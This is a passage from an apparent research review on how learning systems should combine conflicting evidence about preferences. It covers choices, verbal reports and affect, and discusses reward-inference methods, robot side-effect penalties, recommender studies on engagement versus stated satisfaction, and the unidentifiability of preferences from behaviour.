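But the guarantee only limits how bad the result can be. If Alice's true weights are [−5, −5] and bags don't matter, the two favourites score −50 each and the $2 flight scores −35, so MIRD can meet its guarantee and never book the better flight. When the simulated trips follow the inputs closely, nearly all of them are on the cheapest or the fastest flight. A reward that explains a half-and-half mix of these has to rank both extremes above both compromises, which requires positive weights on cost and time. MIRD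 would then infer that Alice prefers higher prices and longer flights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that MIRD misses intermediate trade-offs when the inputs conflict on more than one feature, as they do in the paper's own flight example.

Their variant with independent features, MIRD-IF, addresses this by simulating behaviour from every combination. Two of the four combinations select the $2 flight, so the simulated trips now include the compromise. According to their analysis, the variant covers both separate errors and intermediate trade-offs, but it meets only the weakest version of the informativeness requirement. It also loses the original guarantee. In the bag example, it would include trips without a bag, which are worse for Alice than either input's choice.

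### Keeping options open in a kitchen

To see how these beliefs affect behaviour, Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulated a robot in a small grid world with jars of flour. The robot can turn flour into either pasta or dough, and it can then use dough to make either cake or avocado toast. No step can be reversed, so making dough rules out pasta from that flour but keeps cake and toast possible.

The robot's planner adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019 to discourage actions with large side effects. For each plausible reward r, let Q(r, a) be the total reward the robot can still expect after action a. The planner calculates how much value the action would destroy compared with doing nothing:

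impact(a) = average over plausible r of max(Q(r, nothing) − Q(r, a), 0)

The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward minus λ × impact, where a larger λ makes it more cautious. If an action would lose 5 points under a tenth of the plausible reward functions and nothing under the rest, its impact is 0.5. The original method penalises whole plans that would have a large impact. The adapted planner applies the penalty only when choosing the next action, so the robot can start on a plan and pause just before it would lose something valuable.

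In the first test, one input gave cake 3 points and toast none, the other gave toast 3 points and cake none, and both gave pasta 1 point. In the second test, both inputs favoured cake. The table shows what the robot did with five of the seven methods.

| How the method combines the inputs | Cake against toast | Both favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the weights | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
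| Bell-shaped errors | Keeps the flour | Makes no cake |
| Equal chance for each mix-and-match combination | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

In the first test, whether the robot should make dough depends on whether either input is right. If one is, the robot should make dough, because it can be used for either cake or toast. If both inputs rank the wrong dish highest, Alice wants pasta and the robot should keep the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count the same behaviour as a success under one desideratum and a failure under another.

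If the two inputs are equally likely to be right about each disputed weight, pasta is the best dish a quarter of the time. Making dough loses 1 point in those cases, so keeping the flour saves 0.25 points on average. But it also delays a dish worth 3 points the other three-quarters of the time. Keeping the flour makes sense if Alice can resolve the disagreement quickly, but not if she is away for the afternoon.

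In the second test, the robot was cautious even though its inputs agreed. One input had a hand-set weight of 1 for cake. The other had a weight of about 0.1, which an algorithm inferred from the cake already in the kitchen. With normally distributed errors, the combined belief had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This left a 22% chance that cake was undesirable, and the robot did not make any. As in simple pooling, agreement between the inputs did not narrow the belief.

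A third test gave toast a weight of 1 in one input and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The desired behaviour was to make dough and stop. Adding the weights always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were less affected by the imbalance than the methods that mix weights, and MIRD did best because two of the four mix-and-match combinations favour toast and only one favours cake. MIRD and MIRD-IF both sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step can assign dough a negative score.

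### Heavier tails

Statisticians have an older way to make a belief respond to conflict without simulating behaviour. They model errors with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large errors are unlikely but possible, instead of a bell curve, in which they are almost impossible. With a bell curve, a value halfway between two distant estimates looks more plausible than either estimate.

Suppose a person's verbal reports imply a score of +5 and their choices imply −5, with equal reliability. If both estimates are modeled as bell curves, the combined belief has a single peak at 0. If they are modeled as Cauchy distributions with a spread of 1, which have very heavy tails, the combined belief has peaks near +4.9 and −4.9, each almost seven times as probable as 0. If the two estimates were +0.5 and −0.5, the Cauchy calculation would give one peak at 0, much like ordinary pooling. Gagnon (2021),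 in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, aims for this pattern, in which the heavy tails matter only when the sources conflict.

The outcome depends on which channel is modelled with a heavy-tailed distribution. If the verbal report has heavy tails and the clicks have a normal distribution, the learner's belief will converge on what the clicks indicate as the gap widens. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that such models can end up rejecting some sources entirely. A designer who treats the choice of distribution as a technical detail may therefore decide unintentionally which channel the learner believes. O'Hagan and Pericchi also caution that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

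### Inputs that no hypothesis explains

Channels can also appear to conflict because the learner's reward function leaves out something the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that carries a cup. In one of their examples, the reward function includes the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. When someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright, an ordinary learner infers a preference about the cup's distance from the table, because it has no other way to explain the push.

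Their remedy is to let the robot estimate how far to trust each input. The method uses the reliability number β from the standard likelihood models, but infers it together with the reward weights instead of fixing it in advance. If some hypothesis explains the input well, a high β fits best and the robot updates its beliefs. If none does, a β near zero fits best, so the robot treats the input as almost random and barely changes its beliefs. It can then ask for clarification, ignore the input, or concentrate on the parts of the task it is sure about.

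In a user study, twelve people physically corrected the robot arm. When their corrections concerned something missing from the robot's model, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target than fixing β did. There was no significant difference when the model included the relevant feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

The method can become confident in a wrong explanation. In a separate test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot's model did not cover. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. Because the robot had a hypothesis about laptops, it became confident that those people were protecting the laptop. More flexible reward models will produce such errors more often. Bobu and colleagues think only more varied input can expose the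 error, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an incomplete list of hypotheses from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

Lowering trust in a channel also works less well for systematic bias than for noise. Suppose that Alice asks for toast once and takes cake ten times, and the learner estimates a separate β for her words and her choices. If she prefers cake, the learner has to treat her request as a coin toss that came up toast, which has a probability of ½. If she prefers toast, it has to treat her choices as ten coin tosses that all came up cake, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. The learner will therefore favour cake by 512 to 1, even with the best-fitting β values for each explanation. A habit or a weakness for cake would explain her choices even if she preferred toast, but no value of β represents a person who reliably chooses against their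 own preference.

### Keeping what the channels agree on

More recent work tries to limit the uncertainty to the part of the reward that is in doubt. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations in which people attended to some aspects of a task and neglected others. For example, someone may teach a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people.

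The robot sorts the features into three groups. It keeps its existing belief about features that the person taught well, discards what it inferred about neglected features, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The sorting relies on an earlier method, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which treats low variation in a feature across the demonstrations as a sign that the person was controlling it. A language model helps filter out irrelevant features.

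In simulations with a robot arm, learning from this partly widened belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

This partly answers the objection that an uncertain learner would pester people. If Alice's words and choices agree on everything except the price of an hour, the learner needs to ask only about that. But it has to tell neglected features from well-taught ones. If it mistakes a neglected feature for a well-taught one, it will keep a wrong belief and have little reason to ask about it.

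Some conflicts disappear when the learner interprets the channels together. *Masked IRL* (2025) deals with vague instructions such as "Stay away". It gives a language model the instruction, a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks the model what the person might have meant. If the demonstrated path bends around a table, "Stay away from the table" is a likely reading. If the path avoids several objects, the method keeps every reading that fits.

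Developers of language models face a related problem when several reward signals score the same answer. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) found conflicting signals for about half of the samples in an image-generation task, and adding the signals together made them cancel out. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove such samples from training. Their method generates several answers to each prompt and compares each with the group average on every reward. The strict version ignores an answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. The method also learns less from prompts where it ignores many answers.

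With rewards for correctness and length, the strict version was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate on a tool-use test than the best alternative. For most of the models, accuracy varied by more than that between repeated runs, so the gain is modest evidence.

Ignoring a conflicted answer also wastes information. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GPDPO* that 23% to 27% of the answers this kind of filter removed matched the correct solution. About 87% of the removed answers were also clearly better or worse than at least one other answer, meaning that one of the two was no worse on any reward and better on at least one. Their method keeps the filter but learns from those comparisons.

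In the flight example, the assistant can be very unsure what an hour is worth to Alice and still rule some flights out. A fifth flight that cost $7 and took six hours would be more expensive and slower than the $2 flight. Alice's words and her past choices both imply that she would reject it, and so does every weighting of the two.

The language-model results do not show that retreating gives a more accurate estimate of what a person wants. Correctness and length are different goals, so their scores can conflict without either being wrong. But Alice's words and choices are evidence about the same preference, so a contradiction between them implies an error.

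### How strong are the objections?

MIRD's most obvious weakness is its scale. The kitchen has a handful of features, and the robot knows exactly what each action will do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments. They tested each setting with five random seeds and did not test whether the resulting beliefs lead to better questions, which was the purpose of the flight example. This objection counts more against the algorithm than against the general idea of retreating when channels conflict, since heavy-tailed models and partly widened beliefs can do that without MIRD.

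The assumption that rewards are linear is more serious. A weighted sum gives every hour saved the same value, but Alice might pay a lot to avoid a nine-hour flight and nothing to cut a two-hour flight to one. MIRD's guarantee requires rewards to be linear in the chosen features, so it may not hold for her. A designer could add a feature for "longer than six hours", but only after realising that this threshold matters.

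The true reward may also differ from anything the two channels suggest. Mixing and matching weights from the two channels fails if both are wrong about the same weight, or if neither reflects something the person cares about. A belief broad enough to cover those cases gives little guidance, as the robot that refused to bake a cake shows. Widening uncertainty in response to visible conflict therefore offers little protection against errors that the channels share.

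Treating the channels equally can also waste information. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more accurately through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they found it hard to put their preferences into words. A learner that knows this about a task should give more weight to the choices. But it should be careful about asking people which channel to trust, because participants often did not recognise which method worked better for them, and many handed their decisions to the less accurate AI agent.

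## Should one channel overrule the others?

One channel should overrule another only where there is evidence that the other is distorted, and no channel deserves priority everywhere. Choices reflect the trade-offs people accept, verbal reports can express judgements that impulsive choices hide, and affect signals can record experiences that people forget. Behaviour alone cannot show which channel is wrong, so every priority rule depends on a value judgement about what should count. The best tests so far ranked social media feeds by what users say they want. These feeds contained less anger, but in the largest study they also contained fewer posts from political opponents. People answer so few survey questions that a platform has to predict the missing answers with a model, which makes its own errors.

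### Choices first

The main reason to trust choices is that they have consequences for the person choosing. Someone who says in a survey that they would pay $30 for a concert ticket loses nothing by exaggerating, whereas someone who buys the ticket gives up $30. Economists call the resulting gap between hypothetical and real payments hypothetical bias. It may explain why Whitehead and Lew's anglers seemed less sensitive to cost in a survey than on real trips. But surveys do not always overstate what people would pay. Morikawa and colleagues' business travellers put a lower value on their time in the survey than their actual journeys implied.

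Putting choices first also stops designers from substituting their own idea of a good life for the user's. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two versions of this position. In the first, choices matter because they reveal a person's true objectives. In the second, which they adopt, choices deserve respect simply because the person made them. Preference learning normally relies on the first version, since it treats a choice as evidence of what the person wants, so it is open to the objection that people sometimes choose what they do not want.

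The objection is strongest online, where a choice may take almost no time or money. Opening a video takes a second, so the argument from cost supports relying on purchases much more than on clicks.

A defender of choices can reply that people also make more considered choices about their own habits, such as cancelling subscriptions, deleting apps and installing software that blocks a website after an hour. This is a good reply, but it changes the rule, because someone who watches videos every night and also pays for a blocker has made conflicting choices, and "choices first" gives no way to decide between them.

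### Reports first

The argument for giving verbal reports priority is that they give people a chance to reflect, while quick choices follow habit and impulse. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning can say at breakfast that they would rather have slept. Reports can also cover things that no single click expresses, such as the balance of a whole feed or a wish to see war news but not before bed.

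Reflection helps little when someone lacks the relevant knowledge. In the news-feed study by Kim and colleagues, two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, and they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based ranking would. People may also say what makes them look good, as Alice might when she asks for avocado toast in front of her friends.

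Better questions can reduce both problems. A platform can ask in private, and it can ask about something the person can judge, such as whether they want more posts like the one on the screen. But easier questions involve less reflection. A one-tap satisfaction rating in the middle of a video is a verbal report, yet the person may give it as impulsively as a like. The case for putting reports first depends on considered judgement, so it does not automatically extend to every survey answer.

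### Affect first

People often rely on memory to decide which experiences to repeat, but memory is a poor record of how long an experience lasted. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched sixteen film clips, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had two versions, one about 45 seconds long and the other about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then judged each clip as a whole.

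The average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted these overall judgements well, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, duration had almost no effect, with correlations of 0.06 and −0.02. In a study of colonoscopy patients, the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03 with the patients' later ratings, although some procedures took far longer than others.

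A hypothetical pair of medical procedures shows why this matters. The patient rates their discomfort from 0 to 10 every minute.

| Ratings minute by minute | Total discomfort | Average of worst and last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 8 | 19 | 8 |
| 4, 7, 8, 5 | 24 | 6.5 |

Like the colonoscopy patients who had an extra minute, this patient will probably remember the longer procedure as milder and choose it next time. Their choice and their later report would agree, and only the minute-by-minute record would contradict them. A learner that followed the majority of channels would therefore pick the longer procedure and cause the patient more pain.

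Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up a person's momentary feelings, with equal weight for each moment. These feelings also have a natural zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Comparing two items cannot establish that point.

Critics doubt that anyone can carry out the sum. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. *Back to Kahneman* points to two demanding conditions. The measure must capture every relevant aspect of how a moment feels, and the value of one episode must not depend on the episodes around it. But the value of a holiday may well depend on the months of work before it, and a sad film may be worth watching partly for the conversation afterwards.

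A more basic objection is that people want things other than pleasant feelings, which is why Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where experience is what matters. Within that limit the argument is persuasive, because a longer period of discomfort would rarely serve a patient's reasons for having a colonoscopy.

But the best evidence for putting affect first comes from viewers and patients who rated their own feelings, and those ratings were verbal reports given in the moment, not affect signals. They support asking people during an experience as well as afterwards, but they do not show that a camera or a heart-rate monitor could replace the question. For 53 patients, an observer in the room estimated discomfort instead, and the average of the worst and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients later said. That is encouraging for measuring strong pain from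 the outside, but milder reactions to a news article or a chatbot's answer are harder to read.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) shows how experience could guide a recommender. Its simulated travel app suggests an outing only if the enjoyment is sufficiently likely to outweigh the cost of getting there, and makes no suggestion if no outing qualifies. The researchers gave the simulated travellers known tastes, but a real app would have to find out how much people enjoy their outings.

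### Discarding only mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel offer an alternative to ranking the channels. They respect choices where they are consistent, accept ambiguity where they conflict, and allow an analyst to exclude choices made in unsuitable circumstances. Their approach depends on distinguishing the options from the conditions of choice. The options are what the person ends up with, such as cake or toast. The conditions include when the person chooses, how a menu presents the options and which option is the default.

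One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. Suppose Alice orders lunch in three settings, each offering toast, cake and soup.

| Setting | Alice's choice |
|---|---|
| Ordering the evening before | Toast |
| Ordering at the counter | Cake |
| Ordering in an app that mislabels the toast as sold out | Cake |

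She never chooses soup, so a learner can rank toast and cake above it, but not against each other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion settles more comparisons without overruling some choice. But the more a person's choices depend on circumstances, the fewer comparisons the learner can make.

The analyst can recover some of them by excluding choices that should not count. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate the decision maker. The app orders are a clear case, because Alice wrongly believed there was no toast. The evidence of error concerns what she knew rather than what she picked. Without that restriction, an analyst could dismiss any choice they disliked as a mistake.

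Even without the app orders, the choice of toast in the evening conflicts with the choice of cake at the counter, and neither involves a false belief. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because making it in advance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. The choices alone can't establish which view is right, so Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

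In this framework, a verbal report can help without overruling anything. Alice saying "I thought the toast had run out" is a reason to exclude a choice, but her saying "I wish I ate more healthily" is not. The approach therefore works well for accidental taps, misleading buttons and hidden prices, but it helps little with ordinary temptation, where choices and reports conflict most persistently.

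### Why behaviour cannot show which channel is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data would show whether Alice's cakes reflect her wants or her weaknesses. They split behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a "planner", which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

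| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best available action | Exactly what they do |
| Always takes the worst available action | The opposite of what they do |
| Acts the same way whatever they want | Nothing in particular |

All three rows perfectly fit Alice's lunches and everything else she does or would do in any situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. If a learner acts on its conclusions without making any assumptions about how people choose, then whatever it does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it loses at least half as much reward as it would from the worst possible mistake.

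Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The three absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants, and the program for the reversed version is almost the same length.

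A realistic account of Alice needs more detail, such as that she wants to be healthy, that sugar tempts her more when she is tired, and that this effect is stronger for cake than for crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such accounts are usually more complex than the absurd ones, though they support this part with qualitative arguments rather than a proof. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

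Adding more channels does not avoid the problem. Speaking and smiling are also behaviour, and a learner needs assumptions to interpret them. "I'd like the toast" could be sincere, polite or a joke. The learner also cannot treat Alice's own account of which choices were irrational as final. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that they have blind spots about their own biases.

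Information about how someone reached a decision can help an observer infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money and expect to win, or may want to flatter the opponent by losing and think the opponent's confidence signals a better hand. Knowing whether the player was thinking about the cards or the opponent would distinguish these explanations, but only if the observer could interpret the player's thoughts correctly. Brain signals would also have to be interpreted correctly.

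The learner needs a normative assumption, a belief about what people plausibly want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Each priority rule includes one. Putting choices first means assuming that people act roughly in line with their wants, putting reports first means assuming that they speak sincerely and know themselves, and putting affect first means assuming that how an experience feels is what matters. Bernheim and Rangel's approach also needs one, because someone has to decide which conditions of choice are irrelevant to a person's welfare.

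Some assumptions are still better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share many normative assumptions. Nobody seriously believes, for example, that Alice hates everything she eats. The hope is that a few widely shared assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough. Designers should state their assumptions openly so that others can dispute them.

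### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and that the impulsive self is an obstacle to satisfying them. In its model, a platform that sincerely tries to help its users can still make them worse off if it treats the time they spend as a measure of what they want.

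A user sees one item after another. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers an urge to see the next one. The paper calls this "moreishness".

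The session has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item on average, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave but stays as long as the urges continue. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. The totals are:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

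The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates its own weakness, so it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains one point from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
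|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 if the user opened the app | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the user's utility falls to zero, and then the user quits. A platform that tracks only session length would seem to be doing steadily well until it suddenly lost the user for no clear reason.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are getting more value. If the content has no moreishness but holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q = 0.9, the average session is again ten items and the utility is 10. Two platforms with the same average session length could therefore give their users very different utility, 10 on one and 0 on the other.

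Moreish content is often also more valuable, so a platform should not simply remove all of it. Suppose that an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility is then highest at p = 0.5, where the user sees six items and gains 6 points, compared with 5 points at p = 0. Maximising engagement would push p to about 0.9, where the user sees almost 14 items and gains nothing.

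Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a single short one would have solved their problem. According to the paper, engagement is a good guide to utility when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. A recipe app might meet those conditions more easily than an endless stream of short videos.

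In this model, the choice to open the app is more informative than the choice to watch the next item, because the reflective self makes the first and the impulsive self may make the second. A platform could therefore learn more by tracking whether people return as well as how long they stay, and by asking how long they wanted to stay. If users want five items and watch eight, the three unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.75. Reducing unwanted items to zero should not be the goal, since a user who never opens the app also watches no unwanted items.

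The model is theoretical and makes important simplifications. It assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will gain from a visit, that items are independent, and that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session. It also assumes that the reflective self should prevail, so it cannot show that this is right. A person who spends an unplanned evening laughing at videos might reasonably decide that their plans had been too strict.

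### Ranking a feed by what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested a reports-first feed with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

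Compared with the most recent tweets, Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more hostile ones. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or other political groups | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
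| Wanting more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users wanted the tweets from Twitter's ranking only slightly more than the most recent ones. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which means that a random tweet from the ranked feed would beat a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. For political tweets, users preferred the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Time spent and stated preferences therefore conflicted on political content, although the two results come from different groups of users.

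Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

The improvement was one-sided. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed and Twitter's did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

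This result challenges a common argument for putting reports first, that reflection frees people from their biases. Milli and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement-based ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. In politics, people may favour their own side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, a reports-first system that hides opponents' posts is working as intended, and anyone who objects is appealing to the interests of society rather than the user's wishes.

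When a user had scored tweets equally, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, instead of at random. Hostile content fell sharply, and tweets from the user's own side did not increase. Because the change only affected ties, it did not overrule any stated wish.

The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to include. The researchers built this feed after the ratings, so nobody used it, and they cannot say whether people would have returned to it or grown bored. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

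### Feeds built by young adults

Kim and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about political variety, from a much smaller sample of 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In a survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it no more than one coin.

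Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The study cannot show how common this gap between giving and engagement is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who did not have one. The test for a gap was also coarse, since a single reaction during a hurried minute could be enough to count as one.

In the interviews, participants chose and ordered posts from a set of fifteen to make an ideal feed for a fictional person. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found these feeds more satisfying.

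The participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement-based feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. Their result may differ from the Twitter study's because the tasks differed. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked them to design a feed for somebody else, in front of an interviewer and with a deliberately balanced set of posts. People may value variety for others on principle and still skip their political opponents' posts in their own feeds. A platform that asks for reports would have to decide whether to ask users what they want to see themselves or what they would show somebody else.

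Two other participants designed their feeds to hold attention. One reasoned that a company would want people to stay on its site as long as possible. Asking people to act as designers can therefore introduce goals unrelated to what a user wants.

### A video recommender trained on questionnaires

Neither study put a reports-first feed into everyday use. The closest thing to a large live test is a system that Li, He and colleagues describe in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). Most of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose platform sometimes shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below a video. Users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

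The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so developers receive less than one answer per 10,000 views. If they simply added these answers to the behavioural data, the answers would have almost no influence on the ranking.

Li and colleagues gave questionnaire answers a separate part of the model. The main network learns from behaviour, while a small add-on and a second network learn from the questionnaires which videos satisfy people. The main network can use the add-on's output, but behavioural data cannot change the add-on, so clicks do not overwhelm the answers. A further training term pushes the main network to rank satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. The final ranking still comes from the main network, so reports get extra weight without completely overruling behaviour.

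The researchers tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, in two settings, against the existing recommender.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

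The gains are small but consistent, and users did not watch less as satisfaction rose. This suggests that at least some changes to a recommender are good for both satisfaction and watch time. The results are weaker evidence that users were better off overall, because the system learned from the same questionnaire the researchers used to judge it, and a week is a short time to notice regret. Asking about one video also cannot show whether someone wishes they had spent the hour elsewhere. In the two-selves model, a user could enjoy each video and still be worse off because of the time spent watching.

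Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire against behaviour. Users showed more positive behaviour than usual on videos they called satisfying and less on those they called dissatisfying. This is a sensible check that the answers mean something. But the answers are most valuable when they contradict behaviour, and agreement on average does not show which better reflects users' preferences in those cases.

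### From a few answers to a whole feed

A million views on such a platform produce fewer than 100 answers. The recommender still has to rank videos for everyone else, including users who have never answered a question, so a reports-first system at this scale mostly relies on a model's predictions of what users would have said.

The predictions can be wrong because the answers come from an unrepresentative sample. Kuaishou's question appears only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, which ensures that the user has seen enough to judge but leaves out people who swipe away at once. Suppose that 40% of views end before the question can appear, and that 70% of those viewers are dissatisfied, compared with 10% of the rest. A survey of the rest would put dissatisfaction at 10%, while the true figure would be 34%. People who answer the question may also differ from those who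 ignore it.

The obvious basis for a model's predictions of satisfaction is behaviour. If the model learns that people who finish a video usually say they are satisfied, it will predict satisfaction whenever someone finishes a video. That prediction will be wrong for exactly the users whose behaviour and reports conflict. A system that relies on it would then be following choices again instead of reports.

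Ranking makes the remaining errors worse. Suppose that 100 videos would all satisfy a user equally, and that the model's predictions on a 100-point scale have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The video with the highest prediction will look about 25 points better than it is, because the ranking selects the largest overestimate. If the model overrates a certain style, such as videos with cheerful music, creators will also have a reason to produce more of it.

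Surveys can help without any such model if the platform uses them to compare whole versions of a recommender. To detect a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 80.7% at the usual statistical standards, a platform would need about 50,000 answers for each version, or 500 million views per version at one answer per 10,000 views. A very large platform can collect this many, but a small one would have to ask more often or look for bigger effects. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* similarly suggests checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, and relying less on engagement where they do not.

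### Which channel for which decision?

Choices deserve priority when people understand their options, give up something of value to get what they choose, and have enough experience to know what they are getting. Someone who has bought the same coffee every week for a year probably likes it, whatever they said in a survey about trying new brands. Watching a video that started playing by itself is not such good evidence of liking it.

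Verbal reports are the better guide when people have time to think, know the subject and gain nothing from answering in a particular way. They are especially useful for questions about how much of something a person wants, such as time on an app, because no single click shows where they would set the limit. A person's answer about a medical treatment they have never tried deserves less weight, since they can only predict what it would be like.

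Affect should have priority when the goal is comfort and the person cannot report or remember discomfort. For example, a patient under light sedation may grimace during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards, and a doctor would be right to respond to the grimace. For most other purposes, current affect decoders make enough errors that their readings are better used to prompt a further question than to overrule the person's answer.

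One system can apply different rules to different decisions. A video app could use a user's considered report to set the session length, use clicks to choose the videos within it, and ignore clicks caused by a misplaced button. The user would still have to decide what happens when they reach the limit and ask for ten more minutes.

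## When does disagreement show that a person has no settled preference?

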